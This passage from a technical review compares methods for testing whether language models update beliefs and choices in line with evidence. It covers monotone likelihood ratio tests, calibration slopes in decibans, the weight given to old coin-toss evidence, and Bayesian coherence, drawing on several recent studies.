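The individual answers were less orderly. In all seven set-ups, reports led to more moves in the wrong direction than facts did, so the models were not simply giving a claim less weight when it was hearsay. In one item about two college football players, the extra sentence claimed that the players were all 10 years old. A Gemma 4 model's answer fell from 80 per cent to zero when this was stated as a fact, but rose to 100 per cent when it was something that "someone said". Doubting the speaker would explain an answer that stayed near 80 per cent, but it would explain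 a rise only if people were more likely to make such a claim when it was false.

Many of the wrong moves could be due to chance, since Jhang mostly took one answer per prompt. When Jhang repeated the prompts for 20 of the hypotheses, the two answers to each prompt differed by an average of 9.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 7.7 for OLMo-2-7B and 2.3 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Depending on the set-up, between 45 and 77 per cent of the wrong moves after facts were 10 points or less.

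In other cases the label may be wrong. One sentence labelled as strengthening described a soda bottle as "launched into the air" during a children's game. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cut its estimate from 90 to 5 per cent, which Jhang attributes to the model inferring a home-made rocket instead of a bottle thrown by hand.

Jhang's results therefore establish an order among averages of single stated probabilities. An experimenter could use the same prompts for an MLR test by sampling each one many times and sorting the answers into bands. Repeated answers vary, at least for the smaller models, so there is a distribution to measure.

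### Verdicts on weak and strong evidence

Cheng and colleagues recorded choices as well as beliefs in their Old Bailey experiments. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro divide each trial transcript into pieces of evidence and rate from 0 to 1 how strongly each piece supported each side. Thirty-five crowdworkers then reviewed the ratings for 435 pieces of evidence and adjusted 229 of them. The original and adjusted ratings correlated at 0.65 for the prosecution and 0.62 for the defence. These figures may overstate the agreement, because the workers saw the model's ratings before giving their own.

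Six models then read the evidence, without the ratings, in three equal rounds, and chose to convict or acquit after each round. One order began with the evidence most favourable to conviction, and the other ended with it. The first round therefore compares weak evidence with strong evidence from the same trials. When Cheng and colleagues told the models to follow Bayes' rule, the conviction rates in that round were:

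| | Weakest evidence first | Strongest evidence first | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.9% | 87.0% | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.7% | 87.0% | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 11.6% | 55.5% | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56.1% | 93.5% | 11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.2% | 84.9% | 18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.2% | 46.9% | 1.9 |

All six models convicted more often when the evidence was stronger, although the smallest model's odds of convicting barely doubled. Cheng and colleagues say the models preserve "monotonicity with respect to evidential strength", meaning that the conviction rate over all trials, which they plot round by round, is higher when the evidence for guilt is stronger. They did not test whether this holds within each trial.

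With only two verdicts, the MLR order requires only that the conviction rate rise as the evidence gets stronger, so these averages satisfy it. A stricter test would need a third verdict between the other two, such as conviction for a lesser offence. It would also need several grades of evidence within the same trial and repeated verdicts at each grade, because rates pooled over many trials can rise even if stronger evidence led to fewer convictions in some of them.

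Other departures from Bayes' rule remained. When the strongest evidence came first, conviction rates dropped sharply in the later rounds, which could be correct, since the evidence at the end of that order may favour the defendant. But by the third round, both orders have presented the same evidence, so a Bayesian would convict equally often in both. Cheng and colleagues found that no model did, even when told to follow Bayes' rule, and that putting the strongest evidence first led to more convictions. An MLR test that used only one order would not detect this problem.

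### Seven levels and two answers

Dong, Hu and colleagues (*Sensitivity or Criterion?*, 2026) recorded choices at more levels. They gave 44 open-weight models 1,880 yes-or-no questions about whether it would be wise to use a certain tool in a certain situation. A fixed rule scores each question from −3 to +3 by how many steps closer to normal the tool would bring conditions. A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture scores +2 in a very dry room and −2 in a dangerously wet one.

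For the 21 models whose answers gave a clear enough pattern, the median share of "yes" answers was:

| Score | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share answering yes | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

Nearly all of the rise comes between −1 and 0. That increase was statistically significant in 19 of the 21 models, but no model answered yes reliably more often at +3 than at +1. Dong and colleagues conclude that the models respond to the sign of the evidence but not to its size.

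Flat rates would be correct for a chooser who understands the situation, because a tool that helps by one step is worth using just as surely as one that helps by three. The score measures how much the tool would help, so it is closer to a payoff than to the strength of evidence about an unknown state. But such a chooser would nearly always answer yes when the score is above zero and nearly never when it is below, and the median model answered yes to only about half of the helpful actions. A softmax chooser would also make mistakes, but fewer as the benefit grew. The flat rates would fit a model that identifies the right direction in some questions and guesses in the others.

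The models also placed the step one level too low. At a score of zero, the tool acts in the right direction but overshoots, leaving the situation as far from normal as before. The models accepted these actions about as often as helpful ones. However, every model accepted actions less often when the situation was already normal.

The median share falls at two of the six steps, from −2 to −1 and from +2 to +3. With only two possible answers, any true fall would violate the MLR order. But these falls may not be real, because the medians are over different models, the questions at each level involve different tools and situations, and each model answered each question only once. To check, an experimenter would have to vary the score within one scenario and collect many answers at each level, ideally with a third option such as using the tool at a lower setting.

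### From ordered averages to ordered choices

As in the earlier example with two types of prompt, pooled choices can be out of MLR order even when no individual case is. The same can happen when each case gives one fixed answer, as in Zeng and Zhang's experiment. Suppose that a model recommends waiting, close monitoring or ventilation for each of ten patients, first on subtle evidence of decline and then on strong evidence:

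| | Wait | Monitor | Ventilate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle evidence | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Strong evidence | 4 | 1 | 5 |

With the stronger evidence, the recommendation changed from monitoring to ventilation for three patients and stayed the same for the other seven. The average recommendation rose, and the pooled choices satisfy first-order dominance. But they violate the MLR order, because the odds of monitoring against waiting fell from 1 to 0.25.

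The published figures therefore cannot show whether language models respond more strongly to stronger evidence. A success rate of 99.93 per cent for individual patients does not imply that pooled choices are in MLR order, and pooled choices can be out of order even if the model handled every patient correctly. Answering the question would require repeated choices for each patient, trial or scenario, in separate tables.

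The drawn-state design avoids part of this difficulty because its theorem pools all the evidence that a state can produce. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) used a design of this kind in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. In each game, one of four buttons shows red 90 per cent of the time and the others show red half the time. The model presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. The researchers know which button was biased in each of at least 1,400 games per set-up, so they have state-conditional choice data.

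The longer games provide more evidence, but models' use of it depended on how much they could reason. Between the shortest and longest games, the success rate rose by an average of 40 percentage points in set-ups with extended reasoning, by about 11 points in those with a short written chain of thought, and by about 3 points in those where the model had to answer in a single token.

The MLR test does not apply to these choices, however, because the buttons have no order. If they were ranked alphabetically, even a perfect player would fail the test, because its mistakes would be spread evenly across the three wrong buttons. The task with three coins avoids this problem.

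In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) report data with ordered answers. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas. The models decided whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease, judged whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and predicted which of two versions of a social science experiment had produced the higher result. They answered some questions with a yes-or-no decision, and others with a point on a graded scale or a range of probabilities.

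Smolin and Wilder then assumed that all of a model's answers to a case depend on a single hidden number, which they interpret as the model's belief. They estimated this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. As the estimated belief rose, weaker models became more likely to act, but only gradually and with a lot of noise. Stronger models came closer to switching at a fixed threshold.

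The statistical model assumes that the probability of acting rises with the belief, so these results do not test the order of the choices. A more flexible version of the model predicted no better, which is mild evidence that the assumption is reasonable. Smolin and Wilder also did not set the strength of the evidence, which varied from case to case.

But the true answer to each case is known, so an experimenter could tabulate the graded answers separately for patients with and without kidney disease. This would give state-conditional data with two states and several ordered actions. With two states, we can always sort the evidence by its likelihood ratio, so Bhatt's condition on the evidence would hold. If the payoffs also satisfied single crossing, a violation would mean that the model had misjudged what the evidence meant, had updated incorrectly or had not always chosen the best answer.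 Five hundred cases would be enough to detect only a large violation, since detecting one as small as Model B's takes about 2,400 answers per state.

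## Do models that respond in the right order also update by the right amount?

A model can respond to evidence in the right order and still update far too much, or not enough. The MLR test usually cannot detect this, because a model that overweights or underweights the evidence makes the same choices as a Bayesian with different payoffs. To measure the size of an update, an experimenter normally needs probabilities as well as choices, and a benchmark to compare them with.

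### Right direction, wrong size

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested language models on biological evidence. Each model read a hypothesis and up to 16 results from other experiments, then stated the probability that a further experiment, whose result it did not see, would support the hypothesis. One hypothesis was that the cancer drug encorafenib raises the activity of a gene in a line of stomach cancer cells. The evidence included a fall in that gene's activity in lung cancer cells and a rise of similar size in skin cancer cells. The hypotheses came from published data on drug effects, on the genes that cancer cells need to grow, and on links between genetic variants and traits. By design, the unseen result supported the hypothesis in half of the cases.

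To follow the updates, Igoe and colleagues took 256 hypotheses from each field and asked for a probability after no results, after one, after two and so on. They expressed each change as a weight of evidence in *decibans*, a unit that Alan Turing and I. J. Good introduced:

weight in decibans = 10 × log₁₀(odds after / odds before)

Doubling the odds takes about 3 decibans, and multiplying them by ten takes 10. In the original urn example, a red ball has a weight of 3.0 decibans and a blue ball −2.4, so drawing one of each adds 0.6 decibans. A move from 50 to 80 per cent is the same size as a move from 80 to 94 per cent, because each multiplies the odds by four.

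The average updates had the right signs. Every model moved up after supporting results, down after refuting ones and only a little after inconclusive ones. (The genetic data contained no refuting results.)

The researchers tested whether the updates were the right size by checking how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. Suppose a model starts near 50 per cent and some results raise its odds by 10 decibans, which takes its probability to about 91 per cent. If 57 out of 100 such hypotheses are true, against 50 out of 100 where the model hardly moved, the true odds are higher by a factor of only 1.33, or 1.2 decibans. The evidence therefore justified 0.12 decibans for every deciban the model moved.

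Igoe and colleagues calculated this ratio for large and small updates in both directions, always comparing cases with similar starting beliefs, and fitted a line. They call its slope β, which is unrelated to the β in Grether's formula. A slope of 1 means updates are the right size on average, and a slope below 1 means they are too large.

Every model had a slope below 1. Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, had the lowest slope, 0.13, when it answered without reasoning, so its updates were about eight times too large. Ibis0, a version of Qwen3-30B that the researchers had trained on hypotheses of this kind, had the highest, 0.89. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fell between the two. Only Ibis0 without reasoning had a 95 per cent interval that included 1, but it repeated its previous probability in 68 per cent of cases, and the slope excludes those cases.

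Some of the apparent over-reaction is noise. For the models that answer in text, each probability was a single sample, and random variation makes updates larger without making them more informative. If half the variance in a model's updates were noise, the slope would be only about 0.5 even if the updates were otherwise the right size. Sampling noise cannot explain every low slope, because one version of Ibis0 gives its probability through a single numerical output, with no sampling, and its slope was 0.41.

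### Would an MLR test notice over-reaction?

A model that multiplied every weight of evidence by 7.7 would have a slope of 0.13 and an α of 7.7 in Grether's formula, so it could still pass the MLR test.

A model can also have a low slope because it reacts to results that have no bearing on the hypothesis. In the drug data, more than a third of the results were deliberately unrelated controls. Biologists had ranked the types of evidence by relevance, and the correlation between this ranking and the size of Qwen3's updates was only 0.07, compared with 0.22 for Ibis0 (both without reasoning). Such errors would add variation to a model's choices and lower the odds ratios between states, but they would usually leave the order unchanged. An experimenter who knows the information structure could detect these errors by comparing the odds ratios with their maximum.

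The models' probabilities were also too low overall. Claude Opus 5 gave a randomly chosen true hypothesis a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one about 75 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so about 74 per cent of the time. Yet their average squared errors, 0.277 and 0.288, were worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50 per cent. Igoe and colleagues then corrected the probabilities by multiplying each model's log odds by one constant and adding another. They estimated these constants from other hypotheses in the same field. The correction reduced the errors to 0.200 and 0.206 and hardly changed the ranking of the hypotheses.

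Most of the error could therefore be corrected without changing the order of the beliefs, so the MLR test would miss it too.

Accuracy and correctly sized updates do not always go together. The numerical version of Ibis0 had the lowest squared error of all, 0.177, but a lower slope than the versions that answer in text. Those versions had learned from a reward of 1 minus the squared error, which is highest on average when the stated probability is correct. (For some test hypotheses, the deciding result had appeared as evidence during Ibis0's training. Removing them changed the average squared error by at most 0.005.)

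### The same results in another arrangement

Two further experiments checked whether the models combined evidence consistently. In one, Igoe and colleagues placed the same strong supporting result first, fourth, seventh or tenth among ten results and kept the other nine in the same order. If the results are independent given the hypothesis, a Bayesian's final probability should not depend on where the strong result appears.

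In the other, they took a supporting result and made a refuting twin by reversing the direction of the effect. Suppose that the first result alone moves a model by +5 decibans and the twin alone by −4. A model that adds weights of evidence should then move by +1 after seeing both. The table gives the average departure from this sum, and the extra movement when a strong result comes first instead of later:

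| | Slope β | Extra movement when first, decibans | Departure from the sum, decibans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.13 | +0.69 | 7.54 |
| Qwen3, reasoning | between 0.13 and 0.89 | +0.20 | 2.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | between 0.13 and 0.89 | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | between 0.13 and 0.89 | −0.27 | 1.55 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.89 | +0.18 | 0.94 |
| Ibis0, reasoning | between 0.41 and 0.89 | −0.27 | 0.98 |
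| Ibis0, numerical output | 0.41 | +1.01 | 4.16 |

The position effects are small. An extra 1.01 decibans multiplies the odds by 1.26. Claude Opus 5 gives slightly more weight to later results, which changes the odds by about 6 per cent. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the effect could be zero. As in the Old Bailey experiments, an experimenter could detect a position effect only by comparing responses to the same evidence in different orders.

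The departures from the sum are larger. Qwen3's departure of 7.54 decibans means its odds are wrong by a factor of 5.7. However, adding the weights is correct only if the two results are independent given the hypothesis, and opposite readings from the same experiment may not be. A Bayesian who saw such readings might conclude that the assay was unreliable.

An MLR test could detect this failure only if it were extreme. With three levels of evidence (the refuting result alone, both results together, and the supporting result alone), the response to both results would have to fall outside the range between the other two responses.

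### Two beliefs behind one answer

Decibans measure how far a belief has moved, but not how firmly the model now holds it. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the start. Someone who has seen 1 head in 2 tosses and someone who has seen 32 heads in 64 both put the probability of heads on the next toss at 0.50. If 12 of the next 16 tosses are heads, the first person should move to 0.70 and the second only to 0.55.

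Li and colleagues call the current prediction the *content* of a belief and the number of observations it is worth its *weight*. This weight is a number of tosses, so it is different from the weight of evidence in decibans. To measure it, they show a model some tosses with a share π of heads, add m new tosses with a share κ of heads, and ask for an estimate. After varying both shares, they fit

estimate = c + aπ + Sκ

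where a is the effect of the old evidence, S is the effect of the new evidence, and c is a constant. The weight of the old belief is

w = m × a / S

For a Bayesian who has seen n old tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

(1 + nπ + mκ) / (2 + n + m)

With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82 = 0.78 and S is 16/82 = 0.195. The weight is then 16 × 0.78 / 0.195 = 64, which is the number of old tosses the belief is based on.

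Because w is a ratio, it does not depend on how strongly the model responds overall. If a model's estimates are always twice as close to one half as they should be, a and S are both half their correct values, so w is still correct. The slope of Igoe and colleagues would detect that error. Conversely, w can detect that a model gives old evidence too little weight relative to new evidence, even if its updates are typically the right size.

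### What were 64 tosses worth?

Li and colleagues measured w in nine open-weight models with between 8 billion and 397 billion parameters. The models received 64 tosses either as a list or as a summary of the counts. To a Bayesian, these are the same evidence. The researchers also asked two questions to which a Bayesian would give the same answer, one about the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses and the other about the probability that the next toss is heads. These are the weights for six of the models, all without reasoning:

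| | Expected heads, list | Expected heads, summary | Next toss, list | Next toss, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Gemma-3-27B | – | – | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

(Gemma-3-27B too rarely gave a usable number in reply to the first question.)

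The nine models gave 64 tosses the weight of between 20 and 53 tosses when the tosses were listed, and of between 9 and 151 when they were summarised. Larger models were no closer to 64. On average, the weights were wrong by a factor of 2.1 in the six models with up to 32 billion parameters and 2.5 in the three largest.

The wording of the question could matter even more when the prompt stated a probability of heads instead of describing tosses. Llama-3.1-8B did not revise the stated probability after 16 new tosses when asked for the expected number of heads, but it gave the same statement as much weight as 54 tosses when asked about the next toss. On the expected-number question, the model would pass the weak form of the MLR test by giving identical answers at every level of new evidence.

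### Why one round of choices is not enough

For a more direct comparison, Li and colleagues paired lists and summaries of 64 tosses that had led a model to estimates within two percentage points of each other. They then added the same 16 tosses to both, with either 4 or 12 heads. For a Bayesian, the estimates after 12 heads and after 4 heads differ by about 0.10. On the question about the next toss, the difference in Qwen3-32B was 0.10 after both a list and a summary. In Gemma-3-27B it was 0.15 after a list and 0.24 after a summary, and in Qwen3.8-27B it was 0.11 after a list but only 0.04 after a summary. In five of the six models with up to 32 billion parameters, new tosses on this question moved the estimate by clearly different amounts after paired lists and summaries. In the three largest models, the differences after lists and after summaries were similar but too large, between 0.16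 and 0.19.

Beliefs that give the same estimate but respond differently to new evidence are a problem for any test that stops after one round of choices. Suppose that two models both put the probability of heads at 0.60 after 64 tosses, and that each bets on heads whenever its estimate is above one half. They place the same bet, so an MLR test cannot tell them apart. Now 16 more tosses contain only 4 heads. If the first model's belief is worth 64 tosses, its estimate falls to about

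(64 × 0.60 + 16 × 0.25) / 80 = 0.53

and it still bets on heads. If the second model's belief is worth 13 tosses, as Gemma-3-27B's was after a summary, its estimate falls to about

(13 × 0.60 + 16 × 0.25) / 29 = 0.41

and it switches to tails. (Both calculations leave out the small effect of the prior.)

Adding a second round does not automatically solve the problem. Both models' estimates rise with the number of heads among the new tosses, so both would pass an MLR test that varied only those tosses. To expose the second model, the old and new evidence have to point in different directions. For example:

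| | Heads in 64 old tosses | Heads in 16 new tosses | Total heads in 80 | Bayesian estimate | Estimate if old tosses count as 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 28 | 12 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Prompt 2 | 40 | 4 | 44 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

Prompt 2 contains more heads, so it should lead to higher bets. A model that counts the old tosses as only 13 tosses gives Prompt 2 the lower estimate. If the experimenter ranks the prompts by total heads, this model's bets can fall as the total rises. A fixed-level MLR test would detect this as an error of order, even though it comes from giving the old tosses the wrong amount of weight.

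### When the model writes out the counts

Most of the discrepancies disappeared when models reasoned before answering. Li and colleagues tested this by asking Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-122B about the next toss. Without reasoning, 64 tosses counted as much as between 16 and 107 tosses should. With reasoning, they counted as much as 58 to 67 should, whether the prompt listed or summarised them. The models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a proportion from the total.

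Individual answers could still be wrong. After a list of 64 tosses and 16 new ones, 64 to 79 per cent of answers matched the true total, compared with 94 to 99 per cent after a summary. The difference came mostly from miscounting. In 183 cases, Qwen3.8-27B wrote down a count that led to a different answer from the true count, and in 179 of these its answer followed the written count. These errors vary from sample to sample, so they add noise but do not change the weight much.

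Writing out counts helps less when a source of known reliability states the probability of heads, because that probability comes without counts. In this case, the three models reasoned to different rules. Some answers used only the new tosses, some combined the stated probability with the new tosses according to the source's reliability, and others calculated the chance that the source was right.

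Leading commercial models did better on the coin task. With reasoning switched off, Gemini 4 Argon treated 64 tosses as equivalent to 58 to 64. Claude Opus 5.5, which cannot answer without reasoning, treated them as equivalent to 66, whether they were listed or summarised. GPT-6 Sol without reasoning treated a list as equivalent to 67 to 72 tosses, but a summary as equivalent to only 39 to 49.

Li and colleagues propose that a model without reasoning makes a new estimate from the text each time instead of keeping a running count of its evidence, and that the weight is whatever this process recovers. They tested this by intervening inside some of the models. In Llama-3.1-8B, they prevented everything after a list of 64 tosses from drawing directly on the first 48. The list's effect on the model's next prediction fell to 34 per cent of its original size, and its weight fell to 29 per cent.

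They also used *steering*, which adds a chosen pattern to the numbers passing through a network. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, steering changed the prediction roughly as much as a real change in the tosses from 25 to 75 per cent heads, and in one case more. After 16 new tosses, at most 12 per cent of the steered change remained in Llama and 24 per cent in Qwen3-8B, compared with 42 and 43 per cent of the change produced by real tosses. A neutral passage of the same length did not remove the steered change. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, the steered change lasted at least as well as one produced by real tosses, so the explanation may not cover every network design.

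### Do a model's own probabilities fit together?

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's probabilities agree with one another, whereas the studies described so far compare models with outcomes or with a coin whose bias is known.

Suppose a text is about someone who is either a chef or a geologist, and the evidence is the sentence "My hands smell of garlic". The prior is how probable the model finds the word "chef" or "geologist" before it reads the evidence. The likelihood is how probable it finds the garlic sentence after reading that the person is a chef or that the person is a geologist. The posterior is how probable it finds each word after reading the garlic sentence. The researchers obtained all three from token probabilities, using a separate run of the model for each, so the model could not adjust one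 answer to fit another.

For each pair of possibilities, Bayes' rule requires

log posterior ratio − log prior ratio = log likelihood ratio

The left side is the observed update and the right side is the expected one. If the garlic sentence is four times as probable after "chef" as after "geologist", it should multiply the odds of "chef" over "geologist" by four. If the odds only double, the observed update is half the expected one on a log scale.

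Imran and colleagues calculated both sides for 6,460 combinations of possibilities, evidence and earlier conversation. The *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* (BCC) is the correlation between the two sides. It was positive in every model and rose with model size, from 0.48 in the smallest version of GPT-2 to 0.74 in a version of Qwen 2.5 with about 15 billion parameters. Its correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.906.

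These models had only been through *pre-training*, in which a model learns to predict text. They had not been trained to follow instructions or to reason, and all were small by current standards, so the trend may not extend to today's chatbots. The method also treats the probability a model assigns to a piece of text as a degree of belief. Imran and colleagues caution that this probability may not correspond to the beliefs that guide a model's actions.

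Like the MLR test, a correlation ignores scale. A model whose updates were all a third of the proper size would still have a perfect BCC of 1. The researchers therefore also reported the slope of the observed updates on the expected ones. Here, a slope below 1 means that the updates are too small, and the slopes ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 in the ten models they list.

This seems to contradict the over-reaction that Igoe and colleagues found, but the two studies used different models and tasks, and noise biases their results in opposite directions. Errors in the predictor flatten the regression line in both studies. A flatter line suggests under-reaction in Imran and colleagues' regression, which predicts observed updates from expected ones, but over-reaction in Igoe and colleagues', which predicts outcomes from observed updates.

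The estimated shortfall can depend on which update is used to predict the other. For Llama 3.1 8B, predicting the observed update from the expected one gives a slope of 0.46, with a correlation of 0.74. If both figures come from ordinary least squares, the reverse regression has a slope of 0.74² / 0.46, or about 1.2, which implies that the observed updates are only slightly too small.

Many updates also went in the wrong direction. Even in the largest Qwen 2.5 model, the observed and expected updates had different signs in 24 per cent of cases. Some of these reversals may be tiny errors where the expected update was close to zero. A fixed-level MLR test could detect these reversals if they affected the model's choices.

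The MLR test can also detect an error that the BCC cannot. Suppose a model wrongly treats red balls as more common in the low urn and updates perfectly on that assumption. Its probabilities are coherent, so its BCC is 1. But it bets high less often when the urn is high, so it fails the MLR test.

### What each method needs

The methods differ in the access to a model that they require and in what the experimenter has to know:

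| Method | Needed from the model | Needed from the experimenter | Main error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLR test | Choices | The state or evidence level, and the order of the actions | Choices that move the wrong way |
| Slope β, Igoe and colleagues | Stated probabilities before and after each result | The true answer in many cases | Updates that are too large or too small |
| Weight w, Li and colleagues | Estimates after new evidence | The share of heads in the old and new tosses | Too much or too little weight on old evidence |
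| BCC, Imran and colleagues | Token probabilities for chosen pieces of text | No true answers | Probabilities that do not fit together |
| Steering and hiding evidence, Li and colleagues | Access to activations, the numbers inside the network | Evidence with known content | Beliefs that rest on no readable evidence |

The BCC is hard to calculate for the strongest commercial models because their token probabilities are mostly unavailable. Intervening on activations requires even more access, so in practice researchers need either an open-weight model or the developer's cooperation.

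Any chatbot can state a probability, but the number is useful only if it reflects what guides the model's choices. Smolin and Wilder found that stated probabilities were relatively good measures of the hidden belief that best explained a model's other answers, especially in the most capable models. In smaller models, a stated probability can miss information that affects the model's other responses. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, hardly used a list of tosses in its estimate but followed the list closely when continuing it.

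Choices alone can reveal how much a model updates if the experimenter varies the stakes. Smolin and Wilder expressed the same decision threshold as a required probability, as the relative severity of two mistakes and as betting odds. For the strongest models, a belief inferred from decisions under two of these forms predicted decisions under the third quite accurately, so their choices depended consistently on the stakes. The predictions were much worse for weaker models.

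The weight w can be estimated without varying the stakes, provided the model's bets depend only on its estimate. Suppose a model has seen 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, and bets on heads equally often after two prompts. In the second prompt, the share of heads is 0.05 higher among the old tosses and 0.20 lower among the new ones. These changes cancel out, so 0.05 × a = 0.20 × S and a/S = 4. The old tosses are therefore worth 16 × 4 = 64 new ones. This method requires many samples near the point where the model switches bets, but the model doesn't have to state any probabilities.
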